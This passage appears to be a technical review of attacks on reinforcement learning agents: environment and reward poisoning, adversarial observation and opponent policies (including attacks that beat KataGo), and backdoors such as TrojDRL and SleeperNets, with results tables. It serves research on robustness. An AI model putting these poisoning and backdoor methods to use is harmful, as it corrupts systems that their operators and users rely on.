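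For a more complex test, Xu and colleagues used LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task in which the pad lies between two flags. The victims used neural networks, and their state was continuous instead of one of a few cells. The attacker controlled the power and direction of the wind. Its goal was to make the spacecraft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps without landing. The researchers obtained examples of this behaviour by training an agent on modified rewards.

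The attacker adjusted the wind after every 80 victim episodes and succeeded if the victim's trajectories were more than 90 per cent similar to the target. The experiments tested three deep learning algorithms: DQN, PPO and the simpler vanilla policy gradient (VPG).

| Proxy | Victim | Rounds of wind changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | DQN | 2 |
| DQN | PPO | 3 |
| DQN | VPG | 10 |
| PPO | PPO | 3 |
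| PPO | DQN | 2 |
| PPO | VPG | 10 |

The number of rounds depended heavily on the choice of victim but not on the choice of proxy. VPG learns slowly, so it also learns the attacker's target behaviour slowly. The DQN and PPO victims kept hovering when the researchers returned them to the natural environment. Xu's thesis also reports that the DQN victim began to drift away from the target towards the end of the first round, and the next wind change brought it back. This supports using an attacker that responds to the victim during training.

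The measure of success in LunarLander is weaker than the one for the grid, where Xu and colleagues counted the cells in which the victim chose the target action. In LunarLander, they measured the similarity between encoded trajectories, which the attacker also learns to increase. If the encoder missed something important, an attacker could increase the similarity without producing the right behaviour. They also plotted 500 trajectories from the poisoned victims alongside 500 target ones and found that they overlapped, but the plots use the same encoder and so could miss the same thing.

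LunarLander might appear to refute Xu's claim, since the attack still worked in a richer environment. But the attacker's options shrank at the same time:

| | 2021 grid | 2022 grid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's states | 16 cells | 36 cells | Continuous |
| What the attacker sets | 16 heights | 36 heights | Wind power and direction |
| Victim's policy | Table | Table | Neural network |
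| Target behaviour | A path to the goal | A path along the border | Hovering near a flag |

An attacker with only two settings could do well in LunarLander even if complex environments make attacks harder to learn. The target also changed from a prescribed action in each of several cells to a single sustained manoeuvre. A later test in Xu's thesis, on balancing a pole on a cart, restricts the attacker further, letting it change only the length of the pole, and only once.

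The larger grid adds both states and heights at the same time, so neither comparison separates the parts of Xu's claim. The published results don't include training times for the small grid or for LunarLander, so they don't show how the attacker's search time differed between environments. The rounds in the LunarLander table measure how quickly a finished strategy works.

### A target that is bad for the victim

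A victim may avoid the target behaviour for two different reasons. The environment's dynamics may make it difficult, or it may be a poor way to reach the goal even when every move succeeds. On a 4 by 4 grid, for example, there are 20 shortest routes between opposite corners, all six moves long. The terrain determines which of them is best, so an attacker that wants a different one only has to change which is easiest. Bector and colleagues write that earlier attacks on grids chose targets of this kind. (The two-goal grid seems to be an exception, since its terrain was flat and the victim still preferred the other goal.)

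Bector and colleagues chose a target path three times as long as the shortest one, which makes the attack harder. Suppose the victim starts in the lower left corner of a 4 by 4 grid and its goal is in the lower right. The direct route takes three moves, while the target path goes up the left side, across the top and down the right side, which takes nine. Even if every move on the target path succeeds, the direct route is still better unless its moves succeed less than a third of the time on average.

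The attacker also has to make the routes in between worse than the target path. The victim could go up one row, cross there and come down again in five moves, or go up two rows and do the same in seven. To make these routes worse, the attacker has to reduce the success rate for crossing to below 43 per cent in the second row and below 60 per cent in the third. It also has to keep the moves along the target path reliable, even though they depend on some of the same heights as the crossings.

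The grid in the experiments had 16 adjustable heights. At each step, the attacker could change every height by up to one unit, and the victim then trained for 80 episodes. An attack had at most 15 steps, so it could take 1,200 victim episodes, and 20,000 practice attacks could take 24 million.

The 2021 attack was still stuck after about 20,000 practice attacks. Since the grid and the attacker's options were about the same as in the original experiment, this is the best evidence here that a more demanding target makes a strategy harder to learn. However, "complex" may be the wrong word for this target, because the path is longer but also goes against the victim's own interest. A long path in a maze with no shortcuts would be easy to enforce.

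Some of the 2021 attack's failure may also come from an unlucky run or from the victims. Bector and colleagues trained that attack only once, because it took so long, and trained each of their own versions four times. They also used victims that explored much more at the start of training than the original ones did, and didn't retest the 2021 attack with an easy target on these victims.

### An attacker that changes how far it looks ahead

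Bector and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to combining the attack's success and the size of its changes into a single score. An attack that achieves most of the target behaviour with moderate changes can score the same as one that achieves less of it with smaller changes. They reward their attacker only for accuracy, the share of target cells in which the victim prefers the target action, and control the size of its changes through its discount factor.

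The attacker looks about five steps ahead with a discount factor γ of 0.8, and about 100 steps ahead, which is more than a whole attack, with a γ of 0.99. Bector and colleagues let γ vary within this range. It falls when the attacker has changed little and the victim is close to the target, so the attacker concentrates on nearby improvements. It rises when the attacker has made large changes with little success, so the attacker considers terrains further away. Looking less far ahead also helps because the attacker can't reliably predict what the victim will do much later. In a separate test with fixed values of γ, accuracy varied more during training when γ was higher.

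*Should Importance of an Attack's Future be Determined by its Current Success?* (Bector, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version, made γ depend only on how much the attacker had changed the environment. According to its pseudocode, the victim started again with a new Q-table after every change, so nothing it had learned earlier mattered and the attacker only had to find one good terrain. In the 2024 version, the victim keeps its Q-table throughout the attack, so the order of the changes matters as well.

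The 2024 experiments compared several ways of setting γ. With the best fixed value, 0.9, accuracy was about 65 per cent by the end of an attack. When γ depended only on the size of the changes, accuracy was about 65 per cent with one measure of distance and 50 per cent with another. The best version based γ on both the changes and the victim's behaviour. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Sending the victim to a neighbouring cell therefore counts as a smaller difference than sending it across the grid, and small errors in estimating the victim's policy matter less.

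This version achieved higher average accuracy with smaller changes than every alternative, including the 2021 attack, in all 20 test attacks. If the methods were equally good, the probability of this result by chance would be about one in a million. That figure takes each method's selected strategy as given, so it reflects differences between victims and doesn't measure how often a new training run would produce a strategy as good as the selected one.

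The fixed discount factor of 0.9 gave better accuracy during training, but the changing one did better against victims whose Q-tables started with different random values. All the attackers had practised on victims with the same starting values, so those without a changing discount factor may have overfitted to one particular victim. The earlier transfer tests, which varied the learning algorithm, did not examine this limit of practising on a proxy.

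### Teaching the target in stages

Xu doesn't test the proposed curriculum, in which the attacker learns to enforce the target behaviour one part at a time. Whether it would help depends on how the attacker divides up that behaviour.

An attacker that divides the nine-move detour by cells might first teach the victim to go up in the three lower cells on the left. But a victim that climbs to the top left corner is still at least six moves from the goal, so it already has to accept a nine-move path, and the attacker has to overcome the whole difference in length in the first step.

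An attacker could instead teach a series of longer and longer detours. Making the bottom row hard to cross sends the victim through the second row, which takes five moves. Blocking that row as well produces the seven-move route, and blocking the third leads to the target. Each barrier remains useful at the next stage. The victim also takes the target action in more of the target cells each time, first two, then four, then all nine. This gives the attacker a signal to follow. However, finding such a series requires some understanding of the terrain, and some targets may not have one.

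The Fast Adaptive Attack also teaches one target state at a time, and its success as a starting point for learning supports the general idea. However, teaching the states in a poor order can waste time.

Another option comes from research, reviewed by Bector and colleagues, on programs that build increasingly difficult environments to help a learner improve. Training such a program by reinforcement learning proved hard, because useful feedback is rare and arrives long after the decisions that caused it. It gave weaker results than selecting randomly generated environments in which the learner still had much to gain. A later method keeps the most useful environments and makes small random changes to them. An attacker could search for terrains in a similar way, but it would keep those that bring the victim closer to the target behaviour rather than those that best help it learn. Bector and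 colleagues point out that an attack also depends on the order of the changes.

### Predicting how the victim will learn

Xu also proposes learning a model of how the victim updates its policy, which would spare the attacker much of the waiting between changes. The attacker could use the real proxy only to check and improve the model's predictions.

The 2022 attack contains part of such a model. Its encoder summarises the victim's current behaviour and surroundings, and its decoders predict the victim's next action and the next state. But the attack doesn't predict how the summary will change after another round of training. That prediction is harder to learn, because the change depends on what the victim explores and on parts of the victim's Q-table that can't be inferred from its recent moves.

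Mistakes in the model could also mislead the attacker. Small errors in its predictions can accumulate over 15 rounds, and an attacker that searches for the lowest predicted cost will tend to find terrains where the model underestimates the cost. Xu's thesis reports a related problem with a defence in which poisoned agents tried to recover by practising on a learned model of their environment. In one cart-and-pole test, agents that used an inaccurate model performed worse than agents that did not try to recover.

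A good model would make each trial faster, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the number of terrains to consider or give the attacker a direction to search. Rakhsha and colleagues didn't need to simulate the victim's learning, yet the search for the smallest change to the dynamics was still hard. A model is therefore more likely to help when the main obstacle is waiting for the victim to learn than when the attacker gets stuck, as it did with the long detour.

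## Experiments with attackers that learn to mislead a trained agent

An attacker can also mislead an agent that has finished learning. This isn't poisoning, because the victim's policy stays fixed. But the attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to learn, or reset it after every attempt, so it is easier to see how the difficulty depends on how much the attacker controls. The evidence is mixed. One attacker learned almost nothing when it had to set thousands of pixels, while others seemed to do better where they controlled more of what the victim saw.

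### Thousands of pixels at every step

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that small changes to the screen image can mislead agents trained to play Atari games. These white-box attacks used the agent's own network to calculate which way to shift each pixel to make the agent less likely to choose its preferred action.

An attack of this kind treats every step separately, so it can miss the worst outcome. Suppose a victim at a junction can go right for a reward of 4, or left to a second junction where it normally earns 10. It prefers left. If the attacker can make it choose wrongly at the second junction 80 per cent of the time, and a wrong choice earns nothing, going left is worth only 2. The attacker should then let the victim go left, but an attack that always discourages the preferred action pushes it right. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest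 Enemy?*, proved with a similar example that such short-sighted attacks can fail to find the strongest attack. (Sun also led the work on poisoning deep learners with unknown dynamics.)

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to learn to plan ahead. In the most direct design, called SA-RL, the attacker treats the victim and its environment as one black box and learns to output the altered observation directly, so its action space has as many dimensions as the observation. An Atari agent usually sees the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels, so the attacker must choose 28,224 numbers at every step.

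### A director and an optimiser

Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, splits this task in two. A network called the director learns how the victim's behaviour should shift, and an optimiser called the actor finds the altered image that produces the shift. If the river robot had a camera, the director would only have to choose between "bridge", "road" and "wait". The actor would then search the permitted images for the one that gives the chosen action the largest lead over the others.

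The attacker loses nothing by having the director choose an action instead of an image, provided the victim always takes its top-ranked action. The environment responds only to what the victim does, so two altered images that lead to the same action have the same effect, and the attacker doesn't need to learn the difference between them. If any permitted image produces the chosen action, the image that gives that action the largest lead over the others does too. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director picks from a list of 18 or fewer instead of setting 28,224 numbers.

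If the victim chooses its actions at random, with a probability for each, the director outputs a direction, meaning how much each probability should rise or fall relative to the others. The changes must add up to zero, which leaves 17 free numbers for 18 actions. The actor then pushes the probabilities as far in that direction as the limit on changes to the image allows. Sun and colleagues proved that some attack that always pushes this far is optimal. Roughly, if moving some probability from one action to another hurts the victim, moving more of it hurts the victim more, so the attacker never needs to stop short of the limit.

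The proof assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly. In practice, the actor usually takes a single step along the gradient of the victim's network. For victims that choose actions at random, it solves a relaxed version of the problem, for which the guarantee may not hold. The director may also fail to learn the best strategy. Unlike the end-to-end attacker, PA-AD is a white-box attack, because the actor needs access to the victim's network.

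### Atari games and simulated robots

Sun and colleagues trained both attackers for the same number of steps against 13 Atari victims, seven of them trained with DQN and six with another deep learning algorithm. These are the average scores for five of the DQN victims:

| Game | No attack | Random noise | End-to-end attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
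| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 1,693 | 256 |

Against all 13 victims, the end-to-end attacker did about as little damage as random noise, and PA-AD did more damage than any other method compared. In Pong, PA-AD reduced the victim's score to −21, the worst possible, by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image with 256 levels. Rounding would erase such a small change on a real screen, so the attacker would need access to the numbers that enter the victim's network.

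The end-to-end attacker did much better against simulated robots, whose observations are far smaller:

| Robot | Numbers observed | Reward without attack | End-to-end attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD even came out ahead on HalfCheetah, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its largest lead was on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 observed numbers, where the director has to deal with only eight motors. Five million training steps on Ant took 3.76 hours with PA-AD and 4.88 hours with the end-to-end attacker.

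A test on Walker gives better evidence of how hard the strategies are to find, because these scores measure only finished attacks. Sun and colleagues trained each attacker with 216 different combinations of settings, such as learning rates. With most of them, the end-to-end attacker had almost no effect, leaving the victim's reward between 4,000 and 4,500. Only one combination brought the reward down to between 1,000 and 2,000, so an effective strategy was available to this attacker but training rarely found it. About 10 per cent of PA-AD's combinations brought the reward down to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10 per cent to between 1,000 and 2,000.

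A victim can look safe for this reason alone. One Ant victim that had trained against end-to-end attackers earned a reward of 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under a new end-to-end attacker, but only 220 under PA-AD.

### How much of this is due to size?

The Atari results are weaker evidence than they seem for Xu's claim that a larger action space makes an attack harder to learn, because PA-AD has two advantages over the end-to-end attacker, a smaller space to learn in and access to the victim's network. The step-by-step attack from 2017 has only the network access. It sets all the pixels by calculation, without learning, yet it reduced the DQN victim's score to −10 in Pong and 17,012 in RoadRunner. Much of PA-AD's lead therefore seems to come from the network's gradient. The director's planning plausibly accounts for the further drop to −21 in Pong and 0 in RoadRunner.

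In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the victim observes two numbers and has three actions, so PA-AD's search space is no smaller than the end-to-end attacker's. PA-AD still reduced the reward to −199.45, where −200 is the minimum, while the end-to-end attacker only reached −128 in the same number of steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because useful feedback is rare in MountainCar and PA-AD saves time by trying only the changes that push the victim's behaviour as far as possible.

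The limits on the attacker also differed between the games and the robots. Random noise within the limit lowered Hopper's reward from 3,167 to 2,101 but made almost no difference in most of the Atari games. An attacker that starts with mostly random changes therefore gets some early feedback in Hopper but hardly any in Pong. The tiny limit in Pong may have contributed to the attacker's failure there as much as the number of pixels did.

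### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite relationship between size and success. Their attacker controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game and can change the victim's observations only by moving the opponent's body. The attack is black-box, meaning the attacker sees the victim's actions but not its network. Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker also acted through another agent, but while the victim was still learning.

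The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only feedback was whether it had won. For each victim, the researchers trained five attackers and kept the best.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. An attacker playing as the blocker won 86 per cent of the time, although it never stood up. It lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1 per cent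 of their games.

The attacker did less well at sumo wrestling, where it loses if it falls. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. The attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two, fewer than normal opponents won.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of the numbers it observes. To test this, they compared sumo between humanoid robots, where the opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers, with sumo between four-legged "ants", where they take up 15. The attackers won much less often against the ants. The humanoid attackers also had more motors to control, so in this comparison the attackers with the larger action space won more often.

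This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it compares only two bodies, and a robot on four legs is probably harder to topple than one on two, whatever it sees. The experiment with the hidden blocker is better controlled, because the runner and the attacker stay the same while the number of visible joint positions drops from 24 to zero. It shows that the attack works through what the victim sees, but testing whether seeing 24 positions is worse for the victim than seeing 15 would require hiding only some of the joints.

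### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

An attacker in Go has few options, since it can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, but the game has around 10¹⁷² possible situations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

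An attacker that starts with a random network loses nearly every game against KataGo, so it struggles to learn how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. The attacker first played published early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Later stages let KataGo search more positions before each move. This curriculum makes the victim gradually stronger, whereas the one Xu proposed would divide up the target behaviour.

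The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged safe, then captured the ring. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. With ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Amateurs can beat this attacker, so its wins over KataGo didn't come from being good at Go.

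The second attacker needed 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation, about 109 times as much as the first. The board, the available moves and the goal of winning were the same in both cases. Part of the increase came from training against a KataGo that searches, but the comparison still shows that difficulty can rise steeply when none of Xu's three factors changes. Here it rose because the easy weakness was gone and the next one was harder to find.

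Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the ring attack. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The researchers also put a victim through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a program with a different type of neural network, a transformer. They then trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched by victim | Attacker's computation, as a share of the victim's |
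|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds, attacker A | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds, attacker B | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 | Not stated |

The 91 per cent came from a new trick in which the victim gives away two stones for no good reason. The other attackers used variants of the ring. More search often helped the victim. Attacker A won only 4 per cent of games when the victim searched 4,096 positions. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, another ring attacker beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, but in 27 per cent when it searched 65,536.

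Victims usually learned to beat a particular attacker quickly. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Xu's account would suggest this imbalance, but the search still took little computation compared with training the victim.

Once someone has found a weakness, others can use it without searching. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported similar remarks made on a livestream by Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who had lost to AlphaGo. Ke said that people can now beat top programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, a method they had copied from weak programs. His livestream remarks are weaker evidence than the recorded matches.

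Recent work on other games also suggests that a victim's strength is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game programs that were closely matched when they played each other differed by 28 points when they faced an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran this test only once for each program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for weaknesses without training an opponent, by searching directly for game situations that an agent handles badly.

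### More weaknesses, and harder to find

A larger space can contain stronger attacks and still be harder to search. Suppose a victim decides what to do by adding up its n inputs. The attacker can shift each input by up to c, and a full shift moves the victim's decision by c, either towards a mistake or away from it. An attacker that knows the right direction for every input can move the decision by n × c. If it picks directions at random, most of the shifts cancel out and the typical total is √n × c.

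The best attack is about 3.3 times as strong as a typical random one with 11 inputs, and 168 times as strong with 28,224. More inputs make the victim more vulnerable, because many tiny shifts add up, but they also make an attacker less likely to find the right combination by luck. With 11 inputs, about 3 per cent of random combinations have at least half the maximum effect. With 111 inputs, fewer than one in a million do, and with 28,224, practically none do.

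The example fits the Atari results well, although real networks are more complicated than a sum and a learning attacker doesn't keep guessing blindly. Random noise and the end-to-end attacker barely affected the victims, while attacks that calculated the right directions from the victim's network did great damage with changes of the same size. Xu's claim about the action space seems to hold for an attacker that has to discover every setting by trial and error, but much less for one that can calculate most of them.

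The opponents in the robot games and in Go could succeed without such a calculation because they chose among a few joint movements or a few hundred moves, and the victim could respond badly in many ways.

### What changes when the victim is learning

Splitting the work between a director and an optimiser, as PA-AD does, could in principle help a poisoning attacker. On the terrain grid, the director could learn which cell's behaviour to change next, and the optimiser could calculate the heights. But the optimiser would be harder to build than PA-AD's actor, which needs to predict only how a trained network will respond to an image and can do this well with one gradient calculation. A poisoning attacker's optimiser would need the model of the victim's learning that Xu proposed, which nobody in these experiments has built.

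The argument that nothing is lost also fails when the victim is still learning. Two images that make a trained victim take the same action are interchangeable, but two changes that give a learning victim the same policy may affect its later learning differently. If an attacker takes 1.5 off the river robot's reward for each crossing, the value of the bridge approaches −2.5. If it takes off 10, the value approaches −11. The robot takes the road in both cases, but in the second it will need far more good crossings before it prefers the bridge. A director that chose only between "bridge" and "road" would ignore this difference, and with it much of what determines the victim's next move.

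Attacks that rely on confusing the victim may stop working if the victim keeps learning. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the blocker that lay on the ground, the blocker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to around 10 per cent. A new attacker could beat the retrained runner, but only because the runner's policy was fixed again by then. Most poisoning attacks, by contrast, depend on the victim learning well.

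The attackers of trained agents also had an easier goal. They only had to lower the victim's reward or win the game, and could do so through any mistake the victim made. None of them had to produce a particular behaviour in a set of target states, so their results don't show how Xu's third factor, the complexity of the target behaviour, affects the difficulty of learning an attack.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares attacks on trained and learning victims. Its attacker learns which of the victim's available actions to remove. In Leduc, a small version of poker, a trained victim lost 0.58 when the attacker removed actions. The loss grew to 2.65 when the victim continued to train without those actions, and a victim that trained from scratch under the same fixed restrictions lost 2.71. The attacker did this extra damage without adapting to the learning victim. However, the actions were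 still missing when the researchers measured the losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm would outlast the attack, as harm from poisoning does.

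## Attacks that follow a fixed rule instead of learning one

An attacker that can change a victim's rewards may not need to search for a strategy. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) poisoned victims that used neural networks, and they fixed the attack's rules before training began. (The first author is Yinglun Xu, not Hang Xu, who wrote the thesis.) Their attacker doesn't know the victim's algorithm or the environment's dynamics, and it has little memory or computing power.

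### Giving up on the best attack

The best attack would be the series of reward changes, one for every training step, that leaves the victim with the worst possible policy within limits on the size and number of changes. To find it, the attacker would have to predict what the victim learns from any series of changes and search for the most harmful one.

This kind of problem can be manageable on small tasks. Rakhsha and colleagues needed one condition for each alternative action in each state, which came to 300 on a 10 by 10 grid. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, observes 17 numbers and controls six motors. Dividing each observation and motor control into ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states, a million actions and about 10²³ conditions. Without this division, the number of conditions is infinite. Xu, Zeng and Singh concluded that the problem becomes too complicated to solve, and that nobody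 can guarantee how close a solution comes to the best one. They also object that some earlier attacks need at least as much computation as the victim's own training.

### A false reward function

The attacker writes a false reward function in advance and reports its values in place of the true rewards. Because the false function never changes, the victim learns as it would in any ordinary environment, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim learns to make it adopt the behaviour the false rewards favour.

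This assumes that the victim learns efficiently. After enough steps in any fixed environment, it should very probably have a nearly optimal policy, and its actions during training should on average have been close to the optimal ones. This has not been proved for deep learning algorithms.

The tampering stays small because the actions are close. If the false function agrees with the true one on the actions that the victim comes to prefer, the attacker only has to intervene when the victim takes other actions. Suppose the victim trains for 80,000 steps and takes other actions on at most 5 per cent of them if it learns efficiently. Suppose also that it has a 1 per cent chance of not learning efficiently, in which case it might take other actions on every step. The attacker then expects to alter at most 4,760 rewards. The provable attacks on small MDPs need few interventions for a similar reason.

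One fixed rule is to reverse the sign of every reward. The policy that scores best under the reversed rewards scores worst under the real ones, but the attacker has to keep altering rewards indefinitely. When the attacker could tamper with at most 1 per cent of training steps, a HalfCheetah victim scored 7,603, compared with 9,610 without an attack. Tampering at random times was about as effective.

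### Two ways to ruin a victim

Xu, Zeng and Singh tested two rules for making a victim perform badly. Both start from an arbitrary policy, which the attacker can generate at random. The action evasion attack penalises the victim for following that policy, and the action inducing attack penalises it for doing anything else.

In a maze where each crossroads has only one correct turn, action evasion blocks the route if it forbids the correct turn at just one of them. With four directions and ten crossroads, forbidding one random direction at each crossroads blocks the route 94 per cent of the time. In an open room, the victim can walk around any forbidden move. Action inducing works better there because a victim that copies random moves is unlikely to find the exit.

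The researchers tested both attacks on four simple control tasks and four simulated robots, using six deep learning algorithms. These are the results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, against two algorithms called SAC and TD3. Each number is the average score of the best policy that the victim found at any time during training:

| Limit on altered steps | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing |
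|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 3,489 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 2,224 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 55 | 2,901 | 23 | 1,501 |

Without an attack, both algorithms scored about 3,500. The attacks also worked in most of the other tasks, with exceptions such as a version of DQN learning to land a spacecraft. The researchers suspect that their assumption about learners does not hold in that case.

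They also compared action evasion with the attack by Sun and colleagues that plans one update ahead. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the victim averaged a reward of 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under the planned attack and 14.8 under action evasion with a random policy. The fixed rule did more damage with less information and was 52 times faster to compute, but the comparison covers only one task and one learning algorithm.

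Depending on the task, the penalties were about three to seven times the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. In MountainCar, every true reward is −1 and the penalty was 2.5, so a simple check for impossible values would have exposed the attack.

### Forcing a chosen policy

A ruined victim is not the same as a victim that does what the attacker wants. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to target policies. Their rule is

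false reward = true reward − Δ × distance between the victim's action and the target action

The distance runs from 0 to 1. If the victim chooses from a list of actions, every wrong action has distance 1. If it steers with a number between −1 and 1 and the target is 0.5, steering at −0.5 is half the maximum distance away and carries a penalty of Δ/2. This is called the adaptive target attack, although it never responds to what the victim has learned.

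Among false reward functions that change a reward by at most Δ times the distance, this one gives the target policy the largest lead over every alternative, because it deducts as much as the limit allows for each departure. It therefore needs the smallest Δ. For the target to win, Δ must exceed

(alternative's total reward − target's total reward) / alternative's total distance from the target

for every alternative policy. Suppose an alternative earns 100 more per episode than the target. If it departs completely from the target on 50 steps, a penalty just above 2 is enough. If it departs on a single step, the penalty must exceed 100. A target that differs from good behaviour only at one decisive moment can therefore require a very large change. The result doesn't cover attacks outside this family, such as those that respond to a victim's Q-table.

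Experiments in an earlier version of the work used random, mediocre and expert policies as targets. The table gives the average distance between the victim's actions and the target's during training, first without an attack and then with one. DDPG is another algorithm for continuous actions.

| Task and victim | Δ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DQN variant | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
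| CartPole, DQN variant | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker, SAC | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack brought the victim closer to the target in every case, and on each task the victim ended up closest when the target was random. The environment, learning algorithm and penalty are the same within a row, so comparing results across it gives evidence about the effect of the target behaviour. The result is surprising because an expert target already earns a high true reward, which leaves the attacker little to overcome. One possible reason is that random policies are easier for a network to copy than a coordinated walk. The attacker's rule is equally simple for all three targets, so the extra difficulty is in the victim's learning of the behaviour.

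When the attacker used up its budget partway through training and the tampering stopped, victims usually kept to the target behaviour for a long time, because they rarely tried other actions and so were slow to discover those actions' true rewards.

### What a target policy costs

The rule needs a target action for every state in which it might penalise the victim. These actions are easy to specify if the target is "always go right", but for a complex behaviour, somebody has to produce a policy that already performs it. The researchers made their medium and expert targets by training agents in the victim's environment and saving the results. To get such a policy, an attacker that claims to know nothing about the environment would need either access to it, a good simulator of it, or somebody else's trained agent.

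Training a target policy can take about as many steps as training the victim, which took 600,000 for HalfCheetah. An attacker that wants something other than good performance must first write a reward function that produces the behaviour, which may take several attempts. An attacker that can recognise the behaviour but not describe it could train an agent on human judgements of which attempts come closest, but collecting those judgements also takes time.

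This still takes far less computation than learning an attack strategy by trial and error, where every attempt includes a period of victim training. With a fixed rule, the attacker only has to solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. That problem gets harder as the task does, but it is no harder for the attacker than for anyone else.

Sometimes the attacker can take the policies from the victim's own data. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* deals with victims that learn from a fixed dataset. Its attacker builds the false rewards from good and bad policies that the dataset covers.

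### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a victim behave normally until it observes a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Most backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning aim to make the victim take one fixed action whenever the trigger appears, so the attacker doesn't need a target policy. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also describes triggers that unfold over time, such as a sequence of actions over four steps.

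TrojDRL, the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, inserts the trigger into some of the victim's training observations. It then sets the reward to +1 if the victim takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that fixed rewards like these can fail in two ways. The victim won't take the target action if avoiding it leads to large rewards later. And if the reward for the target action is high, the victim may take a longer route to see more triggers, which worsens its normal performance.

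The SleeperNets attack offsets the effect of future rewards. On a step with the trigger, it replaces the reward with 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of future rewards. Suppose a different action leads to future rewards with a discounted value of 50. The victim receives −50 now and 50 later, for a total of 0, whereas the target action always totals 1. The attack also adjusts the reward on the previous step so that the trigger doesn't change the value of reaching that state.

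The attacker has to estimate the value of the future, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. It waits until an episode ends, adds up the rewards that actually followed and edits the record before the victim learns from it. This requires access to the computer on which the victim trains. The researchers compared SleeperNets with a version of TrojDRL that can't control the victim's actions:

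| Environment | Success, SleeperNets | Success, TrojDRL | Normal performance, SleeperNets | Normal performance, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
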